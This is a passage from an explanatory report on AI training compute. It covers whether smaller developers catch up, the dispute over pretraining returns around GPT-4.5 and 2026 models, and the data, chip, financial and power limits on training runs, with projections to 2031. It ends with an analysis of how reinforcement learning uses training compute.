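The gap peaks at 24% after about 3.3 years. By then, the richer developer has removed much of its remaining loss, so further spending reduces it only slightly, while the poorer one is still making large gains. The gap falls to about 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. The peak comes earlier, at about 2.9 years, with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, and at around ten years with the much smaller exponent from Kaplan's 2020 work.

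Nobody could follow this path for twenty years. The richer developer would be spending $336 million on a run after ten years and more than $100 trillion after twenty, about the yearly output of the world economy. But the argument does not depend on endless growth, because the gap hardly changed when the MIT team modelled a slowdown or halt in spending growth after five years.

Their real-world evidence is mixed. The gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. When they grouped models by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. The first comparison is based on the price of using a model, which a rich developer can lower by spending more on training. The second is closer to the claim about training budgets and doesn't support it.

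### Does a smaller gap mean a smaller advantage?

The gap in the formula is the difference between the two developers' losses. It shrinks after peaking at 3.3 years, but the ratio of their losses above the floor grows by about 22% a year for as long as the richer developer keeps raising its budget. At the peak, the poorer developer's model has about twice as much loss above the floor as its rival's, and after ten years it has about seven times as much. The poorer developer therefore catches up if a model's value depends on the difference, but falls further behind every year if it depends on the ratio.

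Fogelson's team, which includes all three people who made the original argument, concedes in a 2026 paper that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. They prove that it always closes on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. On a score that has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only about 2% when compute increases from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

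They give the example of two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so eventually a cheap model will be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and there's no obvious maximum length. In the simple token model, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, and a model with seven times the error could only handle tasks one-seventh as long. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, each doubling in length would take about 50 times the compute.

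Chess shows how both can be true. Engines may keep getting stronger with more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat any human, so a larger computer helps someone who has to beat another engine but not someone who only wants to beat humans.

The assumption that a slightly better model is worth only slightly more also fails when models compete. If a contract goes entirely to the best model, a model with a tiny lead can win the whole reward. The original paper acknowledged a similar problem in contests where an opponent can search for situations that the weaker model handles badly. It also acknowledged that its argument covers models learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and that RL and synthetic data could teach them skills that this text doesn't contain.

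The Chinchilla formula is a less serious weakness. The largest runs of 2026 may have used over 2,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and Hoffmann's team saw slight curvature in their results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and tested it on runs up to 50 times larger. The formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula with lower prediction errors in most tests. On one large set of experiments, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of Chinchilla's, but it was hardly better in the test that extrapolated furthest. These problems make the dates in the MIT calculation unreliable, but they don't affect the central argument, which depends only on loss continuing to approach a floor. The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text, which may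 run short. In addition, some efficiency improvements help large runs more than small ones.

The claim that small budgets catch up is therefore convincing only for tasks where a model can do well enough that people stop wanting better performance. Long software projects and scientific research don't seem to be tasks of this kind, and they are what frontier developers most want to sell.

### GPT-4.5 and the dispute over returns

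The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is one of the more careful sceptics about pretraining. In January 2025, he wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that scaling up training had "run into challenges" since GPT-4. By October, he was writing in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the scale-up had "stalled out".

Replying to critics, Ord said that the scaling laws may well still hold, but that growth in frontier pretraining compute had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. Each tenfold increase also seemed to bring smaller practical benefits, he said, perhaps because developers had already used all the books and were left with material like Reddit comments. He estimated that pretraining's contribution to AI progress had roughly halved since before GPT-4, but said the slump might be temporary.

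GPT-4.5 was his main evidence. OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's compute, was disappointed and soon withdrew it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

Nesov answered this kind of argument in a comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a 2025 online essay. He thought GPT-4.5 was very impressive next to the original GPT-4, but disappointed people because they compared it with newer models, some of which had probably used about four times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as those models, and by the Chinchilla law a threefold increase removes just 15–18% of the loss above the floor. Nesov expected the training systems of 2028–2030 to be 120 to 250 times as powerful as the one behind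 GPT-4.5, and he didn't think anyone could judge the effect of that increase from a threefold one.

Nesov also argued that the hardware to use a model like GPT-4.5 properly didn't exist yet. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. If the model is too large for one server, its parameters are spread over several, and each token has to pass through them in turn. He estimated that a compute-optimal model of GPT-4.5's scale would have about 7 trillion parameters and need five of the eight-chip servers of the time, limiting it to about 44 tokens per second. Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks could hold the whole model, but few were running when OpenAI released it. The same bottleneck would slow RL, because it requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 trained to reason.

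Nesov makes the stronger argument about GPT-4.5. Its competitors used newer methods, and some had reasoning training, so its reception is weak evidence about the value of pretraining compute. It does show that a bigger pretraining run wasn't enough by itself to win customers. Nesov's parameter count is a guess, and he acknowledges that GPT-4.5 may have been smaller.

### The large models of 2026

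Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores. The company tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to improve that much.

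Larger pretraining is a likely cause of the leap, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the company had used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov thinks the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP estimated for the largest runs of 2026 probably applies to Mythos 5, the version released in June. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and not to help from AI models, but that doesn't settle how much of the improvement came from scale. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This is weak evidence for scale, because a new research method that was enough to cause the leap might have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless the method came too late for that model.

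The leap may also be smaller than Anthropic's scores suggest. The analysis mentions an attempt to convert those scores to Epoch AI's public scale, which gave a less impressive result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. That would be evidence against the value of pretraining scale if GPT-5.5 had used much less compute, but Nesov thinks it may have been about as large.

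Given these models, "stalled out" seems to describe a pause. Ord's estimate that pretraining's contribution had halved is harder to dismiss, but slower compute growth could explain it without lower returns. If growth falls from tenfold a year to threefold, developers complete about half as many tenfold increases each year, so pretraining contributes about half as much even if each increase is as valuable as before.

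His tenfold figure also fits the earliest GPT models better than the later ones. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, released just under three years later, used about 67 times as much. If the estimate for the largest runs of 2026 is right, compute has kept growing at almost the same pace. The lower estimate, which assumes training in 16-bit numbers, implies growth of about threefold a year, as Ord said. Even at that rate, the number of tenfold increases per year would be only about a quarter lower than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

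Nesov expects a model in 2028 to have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of the 2026 models. By the Chinchilla law, that would cut the loss above the floor by roughly 40%. He guesses that the improvement would be about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, and that the next step, to 2031, would be about a third smaller.

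## What could stop training runs from growing

A larger training run requires more text, time, chips, money and electricity. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, and none of these inputs can keep growing that fast, so the pace has to slow. The limits would take effect at different times, and most would make growth slower or more expensive without stopping it.

### Running short of text

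Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using the rest more than once. In 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast from September 2025. At that rate, a developer that used 40 trillion tokens in 2025 would need about 300 trillion in 2027 and more than 1,000 trillion in 2029.

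Nesov reaches a similar date by a different method. He assumes developers can collect 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest from images, video and other data. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter than other models, so he estimates that a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 would ideally use 350 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would ideally use 900 trillion, 4.5 times as many as he assumes developers can collect.

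Developers can repeat the data they have. Nesov's earlier essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, cites experiments in which training on the same text up to about five times worked almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further passes, up to 15, still helped somewhat. In the same experiments, training twice on the better half of a collection worked better than training once on all of it, so adding poor text can be worse than repeating good text.

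For larger shortages, Nesov suggests dividing the shortage equally between more repetition and a bigger model. With a 4.5-fold shortage in 2028, a developer would make its model about 2.1 times larger than the ideal (the square root of 4.5) and go through the data about 2.1 times, using the same compute. If repeated tokens are as useful as new ones, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor would be only about 4% higher, which is equivalent to losing about a sixth of the compute. By 2031, when Nesov expects a 15-fold shortage, it would be 12% higher, equivalent to losing nearly half of the compute.

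Those figures are probably too optimistic. The rule for splitting the shortage comes from runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, two billion times smaller than the one Nesov expects in 2028, and mixture-of-experts models seem to tolerate less repetition than others. A commenter on his essay argued that huge datasets are already repetitive, since ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more than the first thousand did. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect these diminishing returns. But he does allow for a bigger penalty than the formula gives. He estimates a 20-fold rise in effective compute by 2028, which would be 30-fold if data were plentiful.

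Epoch AI suggests that images, video and audio might increase the stock of public data tenfold or more. Its earlier *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated only a threefold increase. Nobody knows how much a model learns about programming or mathematics from a trillion tokens of video.

Models can also write training data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. A model's own text may contain little that the model doesn't already know, so training on it works best where software can check the result, for example by running a program against tests. One experiment found gains without such checks. Researchers trained a model to recognise how documents relate to each other and then had it write new ones. Training on the new documents gave models of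 3 billion and 6 billion parameters up to 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the benefit may not carry over to them.

The shortage of text therefore probably begins in 2027, but it acts more like a tax on compute than a barrier.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year. But a long run has a drawback, because the developer has to choose its methods and chips at the start, and a competitor that starts later can use better ones.

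Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computation, but with older methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold per dollar, or about 4.05-fold together. The value of the run is then proportional to

**L × 4.05^(−L)**

This is highest when L is 1 / ln 4.05 years, or about 8.6 months. Training for longer than that gives a worse model than starting later would have. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

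If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Faster research would also shorten the best length for a run, to under six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. But developers can sometimes add new chips during a run, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

### Chips and money

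The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that supply doubles every year. Starting from 10%, the share would reach 20% after one year, 40% after two and 100% after 3.3.

The actual share is still much smaller than 10%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. The 200,000 H100s assumed earlier for the largest runs of 2026 would be just over 1% of that. If the share doubles every year, it reaches 10% at the end of 2028 and 100% in early 2032.

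No single developer could get all the world's chips, so the practical limit comes sooner. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied American company might control a third of the country's AI data-centre power and give 80% of that to one run, or about 26% of the national total. If one run could likewise use about 26% of the world's chips, the largest run would reach that limit in spring 2030.

A developer's own budget is a more immediate constraint, but the leaders' budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar also buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so Anthropic could buy roughly six times as much compute each year as the year before, and OpenAI 4.5 times as much. At those rates, a developer can make its largest run five times bigger every year while using about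 the same fraction of its compute.

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking chips that others would have used. There is still room for this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. But if the top two have 20% between them and their share grows by a third each year, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production.

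Chipmakers would then have to speed up, which would take far more money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips improved 1.49-fold each year, the industry would have to spend 2.7 times as much each year to quadruple new compute annually. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this growth would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically accelerating the economy.

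A lack of willing lenders doesn't seem to be limiting training runs yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres, under a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, mostly at their own risk, and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

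The deal shows that investors will lend against a young company's future revenue, but also how much they rely on guarantees from bigger companies. Those companies have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth at the same pace would depend heavily on borrowing.

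In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expected money to become the main limit around the end of the decade. The cost of a leading training system was growing 2.35-fold a year, which would take it from $22–28 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought it probably couldn't reach $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then.

### Electricity and construction

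Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. It started from Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, leaving an increase of about 200-fold. Epoch AI later extrapolated the trend in power use and got about 10 gigawatts by 2030.

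Six gigawatts is only slightly more than 1% of average US electricity generation, but delivering it all to one place is hard. The country's largest power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and existing customers have already contracted for much of the output of large plants. The 2024 forecast was for single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A developer could get more by building its own gas or solar plants, but would have to start three to five years ahead.

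A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build, so developers have already had to start on the sites they will use in 2028. Epoch AI expects one of these sites, Meta's Hyperion, to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, it could complete a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, slightly more than Nesov expects for the largest run of that year.

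Compute at the largest single sites is growing more slowly than fivefold a year. The record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The planned pace is slower, at about 2.2-fold a year, between Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, and Hyperion, with 3.7 million.

### Training across several sites

A developer can get around the limits of one site by linking several. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites then combine the adjustments they calculated for the model's parameters. Google reported using more than one data centre to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Developers rarely publish such details, so it's unclear how large the multi-site runs of 2025 and 2026 were.

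The potential gain is easier to estimate. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1 million H100 equivalents in November 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which it shares with OpenAI, would add another 1.2 million. Together, the sites would have nearly one and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2.

Communication between chips is the main difficulty. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, an online account of conversations and a lecture, explains why it gets worse as runs grow. In the standard method, adding chips shortens the time needed to compute each update, because each chip has less work, but not the time needed to exchange the results, which depends on the size of the model and the speed of the network. Past a certain number of chips, they spend much of their time waiting, and the developer has to divide the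 work in more complicated ways.

Between large data centres, this problem looks manageable. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so one 16-bit number for each comes to about 26 trillion bits. Epoch AI expected links between data centres to carry 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second, enough to send that much in a few thousandths of a second. It estimated that such links would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

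Decentralised training, which uses computers scattered across the ordinary internet, is much harder. Over a connection of a billion bits per second, the same exchange would take about seven hours. DeepSeek's software adjusted V4 Pro's parameters at least 350,000 times, so exchanging everything each time would take about 280 years. A decentralised run therefore has to exchange results far less often or compress them heavily. Decentralised training could let people with small budgets pool their computers, but it isn't an obvious way to carry out a run larger than the leaders' own.

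Even with perfect networks, a developer can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. Each update depends on the one before, and processing more text in each update stops helping much beyond a certain batch size. Epoch AI estimated that this would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 2,000 times the largest runs of 2026.

### Bugs, and models too big to use

More chips also mean more ways for a run to go wrong. The same account describes a fault that reportedly slowed the original GPT-4 run. The chips were adding many small numbers in a 16-bit format that leaves wider gaps between larger numbers. Once a running total is large enough, adding 1 rounds back to the old total, so adding 1 ten thousand times can give a sum several times too small.

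The account also repeats a rumour that Llama 4's training assigned tokens to sub-networks in a way that depended on later tokens in the text. If so, the model received hints during training that it couldn't have when writing. The person who told these stories expected new kinds of faults at each larger scale. This evidence is secondhand, but it gives developers a good reason not to jump straight to a run ten times larger than any before. A hidden fault also wastes more money in a larger run.

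A finished model must also run quickly enough for users and for RL. Nesov calculated how large a model could be while producing up to 80 tokens per second. He assumed a technique that yields about three tokens each time the chips read through the model, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds per reading. Nvidia's GB200 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If parameters fill half of the memory and users' conversations fill the other half, each rack of chips takes 12 milliseconds to read its parameters, and reading a conversation adds 12 milliseconds in total across all the racks. Two racks therefore need 36 milliseconds, just within the limit, but three would need 48. Two racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format.

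By this method, the limit was tightest in 2024. The ideal model for the compute available to a large run that year would have had about 4.2 trillion parameters, but the hardware could serve only 1.1–1.3 trillion at that speed. This may be another reason models stayed small after GPT-4. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, well below the new limit of 20–27 trillion.

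Nesov expects a model with 240 trillion parameters in 2028, which would depend on Nvidia's planned Kyber racks. One commenter pointed to reports that Nvidia had delayed them. Without Kyber, the limit on model size would stay at about 83 trillion parameters. By Nesov's method, though, a developer could still put the same training compute into a model of about 75 trillion parameters that uses a larger fraction of them for each token. This would lose about half of the effective compute.

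### Projections to 2031

Nesov combined these limits into a projection for the largest pretraining runs.

| Year | Power for pretraining | Compute (FLOP) | Total parameters | Ideal data compared with 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 0.8 times |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 30 trillion | 1.75 times |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 4.5 times |
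| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 650 trillion | 9 times |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 790 trillion | 10 times |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 trillion | 15 times |

In this projection, compute grows about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from then until 2031. The slowdown comes mostly from the supply of data centres. Nesov assumes that a leading developer has 10 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2027, 17 at the end of 2028, 28 in 2029 and 40 in 2030, and that it uses between a quarter and a third of this for one run. The 2027 figure fits OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI cites. The later figures depend on an estimate of global supply by SemiAnalysis and on guesses about chips that Nvidia hasn't released.

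He also keeps the 2026 estimate's assumptions that training lasts three months, uses 8-bit numbers and runs at 40% utilisation. A developer willing to train for nearly nine months could do almost three times as much computation with the same chips. But a developer might prefer to use some of the chips to serve paying customers, which would make its training runs smaller.

Epoch AI expects the largest run to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, the same as Nesov's figure, and describes this as a continuation of four- to fivefold annual growth. But going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 10²⁹ in 2030 requires only about threefold growth a year. Fivefold growth would produce a run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the middle of 2030. So even Epoch's forecast of continued scaling allows for a considerable slowdown from the recent trend.

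The 2024 forecast was slightly higher, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It calculated a separate ceiling for each constraint in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time needed for successive updates | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

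The ranges are too wide to show which limit will matter most, but Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. The ranges also cover only what is technically possible, not whether anyone will pay for it.

*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic about the period after 2028. It expects compute to grow 1.4-fold a year once spending levels off. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. One commenter thought growth would be faster because chip factories would keep expanding and chip designers would have to cut their profit margins. He suggested about 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another expected AI progress to slow visibly only two or three years after compute growth did, since developers would still be learning to use the compute they had.

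Nesov's newer projection still includes a slowdown, but a later and milder one. The broad agreement between these forecasts is some evidence for them, although they share many of the same inputs and so could all be wrong together. Training runs will most likely grow three- to fourfold a year until about 2028, then closer to twofold a year, with a further slowdown if spending stops rising.

That would still be a rise. Chips work for years after a developer buys them, so even constant spending adds to the stock for a while, and each year's chips are better than the last. With no growth in spending, improvement of 1.4-fold a year would make the largest run more than five times bigger after five years. The largest runs would shrink only if something took compute away from them. Investors could withdraw, governments could restrict training, or a war could interrupt the chip supply. Developers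 could also decide that their compute is more useful elsewhere, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

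## Reinforcement learning as a second way to use training compute

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, because OpenAI had found another way to use compute, reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining needs text to imitate, but RL needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, so people don't have to write out good solutions if software can recognise them.

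### One step of RL

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from 2026, describes the procedure for a model that uses about 35 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. Given a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model first makes 16 attempts, each a long stretch of reasoning followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A program compares the final answers with the known one. If no attempt is right, or more than 12 are, the software drops the problem. Otherwise the model makes another 112 attempts, and the software keeps the problem if between 13 and 102 of the 128 are correct.

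It then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

**advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards**

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If the attempts had all been right or all been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

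Rewarding whole solutions is a crude way to give credit, because a useless detour in a correct solution gets the same reward as the step that solved the problem. The method depends on such errors averaging out over many attempts, and Microsoft used up to 12,000 for each adjustment to the model. For programming tasks, the model edits files and runs commands in an isolated copy of a real software project, and tests run on the result determine its score.

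Learning from a token takes about six operations per active parameter. In RL the model also has to generate the token, which takes about two more, so RL compute is roughly 8 × active parameters × tokens generated. Microsoft pretrained its base model on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To use as much compute on RL, the model would have to generate about 22 trillion tokens, enough for nearly 9 million problems with 128 attempts each and 20,000 tokens per attempt.

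### Learning to think for longer

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it can spend more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens. If attempts that include checking the work or trying a second approach succeed more often, reinforcement learning makes them more common, and the model's reasoning gets longer. Microsoft first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000.

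Longer reasoning also uses more compute, so for most of the training Microsoft subtracted a length penalty from the reward. An attempt of the maximum length lost 0.2 points on a problem that the model solved 80% of the time, but only 0.025 on one that it solved 10% of the time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, under a similar penalty, the model first improved on some tests by thinking for longer, then began solving problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

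Inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. The newer model was only slightly better when both gave equally long answers. Most of its overall advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Ord also cites two earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute.

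Extra inference is good value for a few very hard questions, but its cost recurs with every answer and can be prohibitive for a service that answers billions of them. It also can't always replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference.

### How GPT-5 beat a more expensive model

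Before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. It says the new RL methods could have given the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. That would have cut the total from $202 million to $22 million, or about a ninth.

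These figures are estimates, not measurements of what OpenAI spent, and even the $200 million is a round number well below Epoch AI's guess. The tenfold saving in pretraining comes from Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors on a few tests, including PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. Epoch AI warned that the data were limited and that the saving depended on the test. Step-by-step reasoning helps a lot on these tests, so the saving is probably smaller on tasks that mostly require knowing obscure facts.

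OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and perhaps gotten an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't do this because it lacked time, compute for experiments and suitable training tasks. Each attempt costs more on a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed many trial runs to make RL work at that size. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

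### Why the saving was temporary

RL was cheap at first because developers used little compute for it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. The table shows what happens if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining compute stays the same.

| Months | RL compute as a share of pretraining | Whole run, relative to pretraining alone | Growth of the whole run in four months |
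|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 4 | 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the compute for the whole run, while the third makes the run 5.5 times larger. Epoch AI therefore expected RL to reach the limits of developers' training budgets, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

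The leading developers probably no longer use only a small share of their training compute for RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

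Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra was leading the Epoch Capabilities Index by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but the index doesn't measure how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

Developers can still match GPT-4.5's reasoning with much less pretraining than OpenAI used. But they can no longer improve the best model much while adding only a few per cent to the cost of its training run.

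### Ord's case against scaling RL

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL teaches a model very little for the compute it uses. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. During pretraining, each new token gives the model at most 16 bits, and about 3 bits once it has learned to guess most of the text. An RL attempt that software marks right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long it is. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits in pretraining. For a million-token attempt, it is 3 million times less.

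A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the average result carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08 bits.

Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn and don't measure what it actually learns. Scoring partial success would provide more information. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether a proof works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. A pretrained model may not need many bits. If it already has eight plausible approaches to a type of problem, three bits are enough to identify the one that works.

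He suspects that the main drawback of RL is that models improve on what they practise and little else. The evidence for this is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Microsoft found that practice on science and mathematics improved its model's multi-step programming, while programming practice did not affect its science and mathematics.

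Ord also argues that returns to RL diminish quickly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Later data on o3 and GPT-5 roughly fit the same pattern. Combining this with the estimated exchange rate between inference and training, Ord calculates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

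The information argument doesn't by itself explain why returns would diminish faster in RL than in pretraining. If RL always taught a model 10,000 times less per unit of compute, it would need 10,000 times more compute to get started, but each further tenfold increase could still bring as large a gain as in pretraining. Returns would diminish faster only if RL taught the model less per unit of compute as training went on, which may partly happen because attempts get longer.

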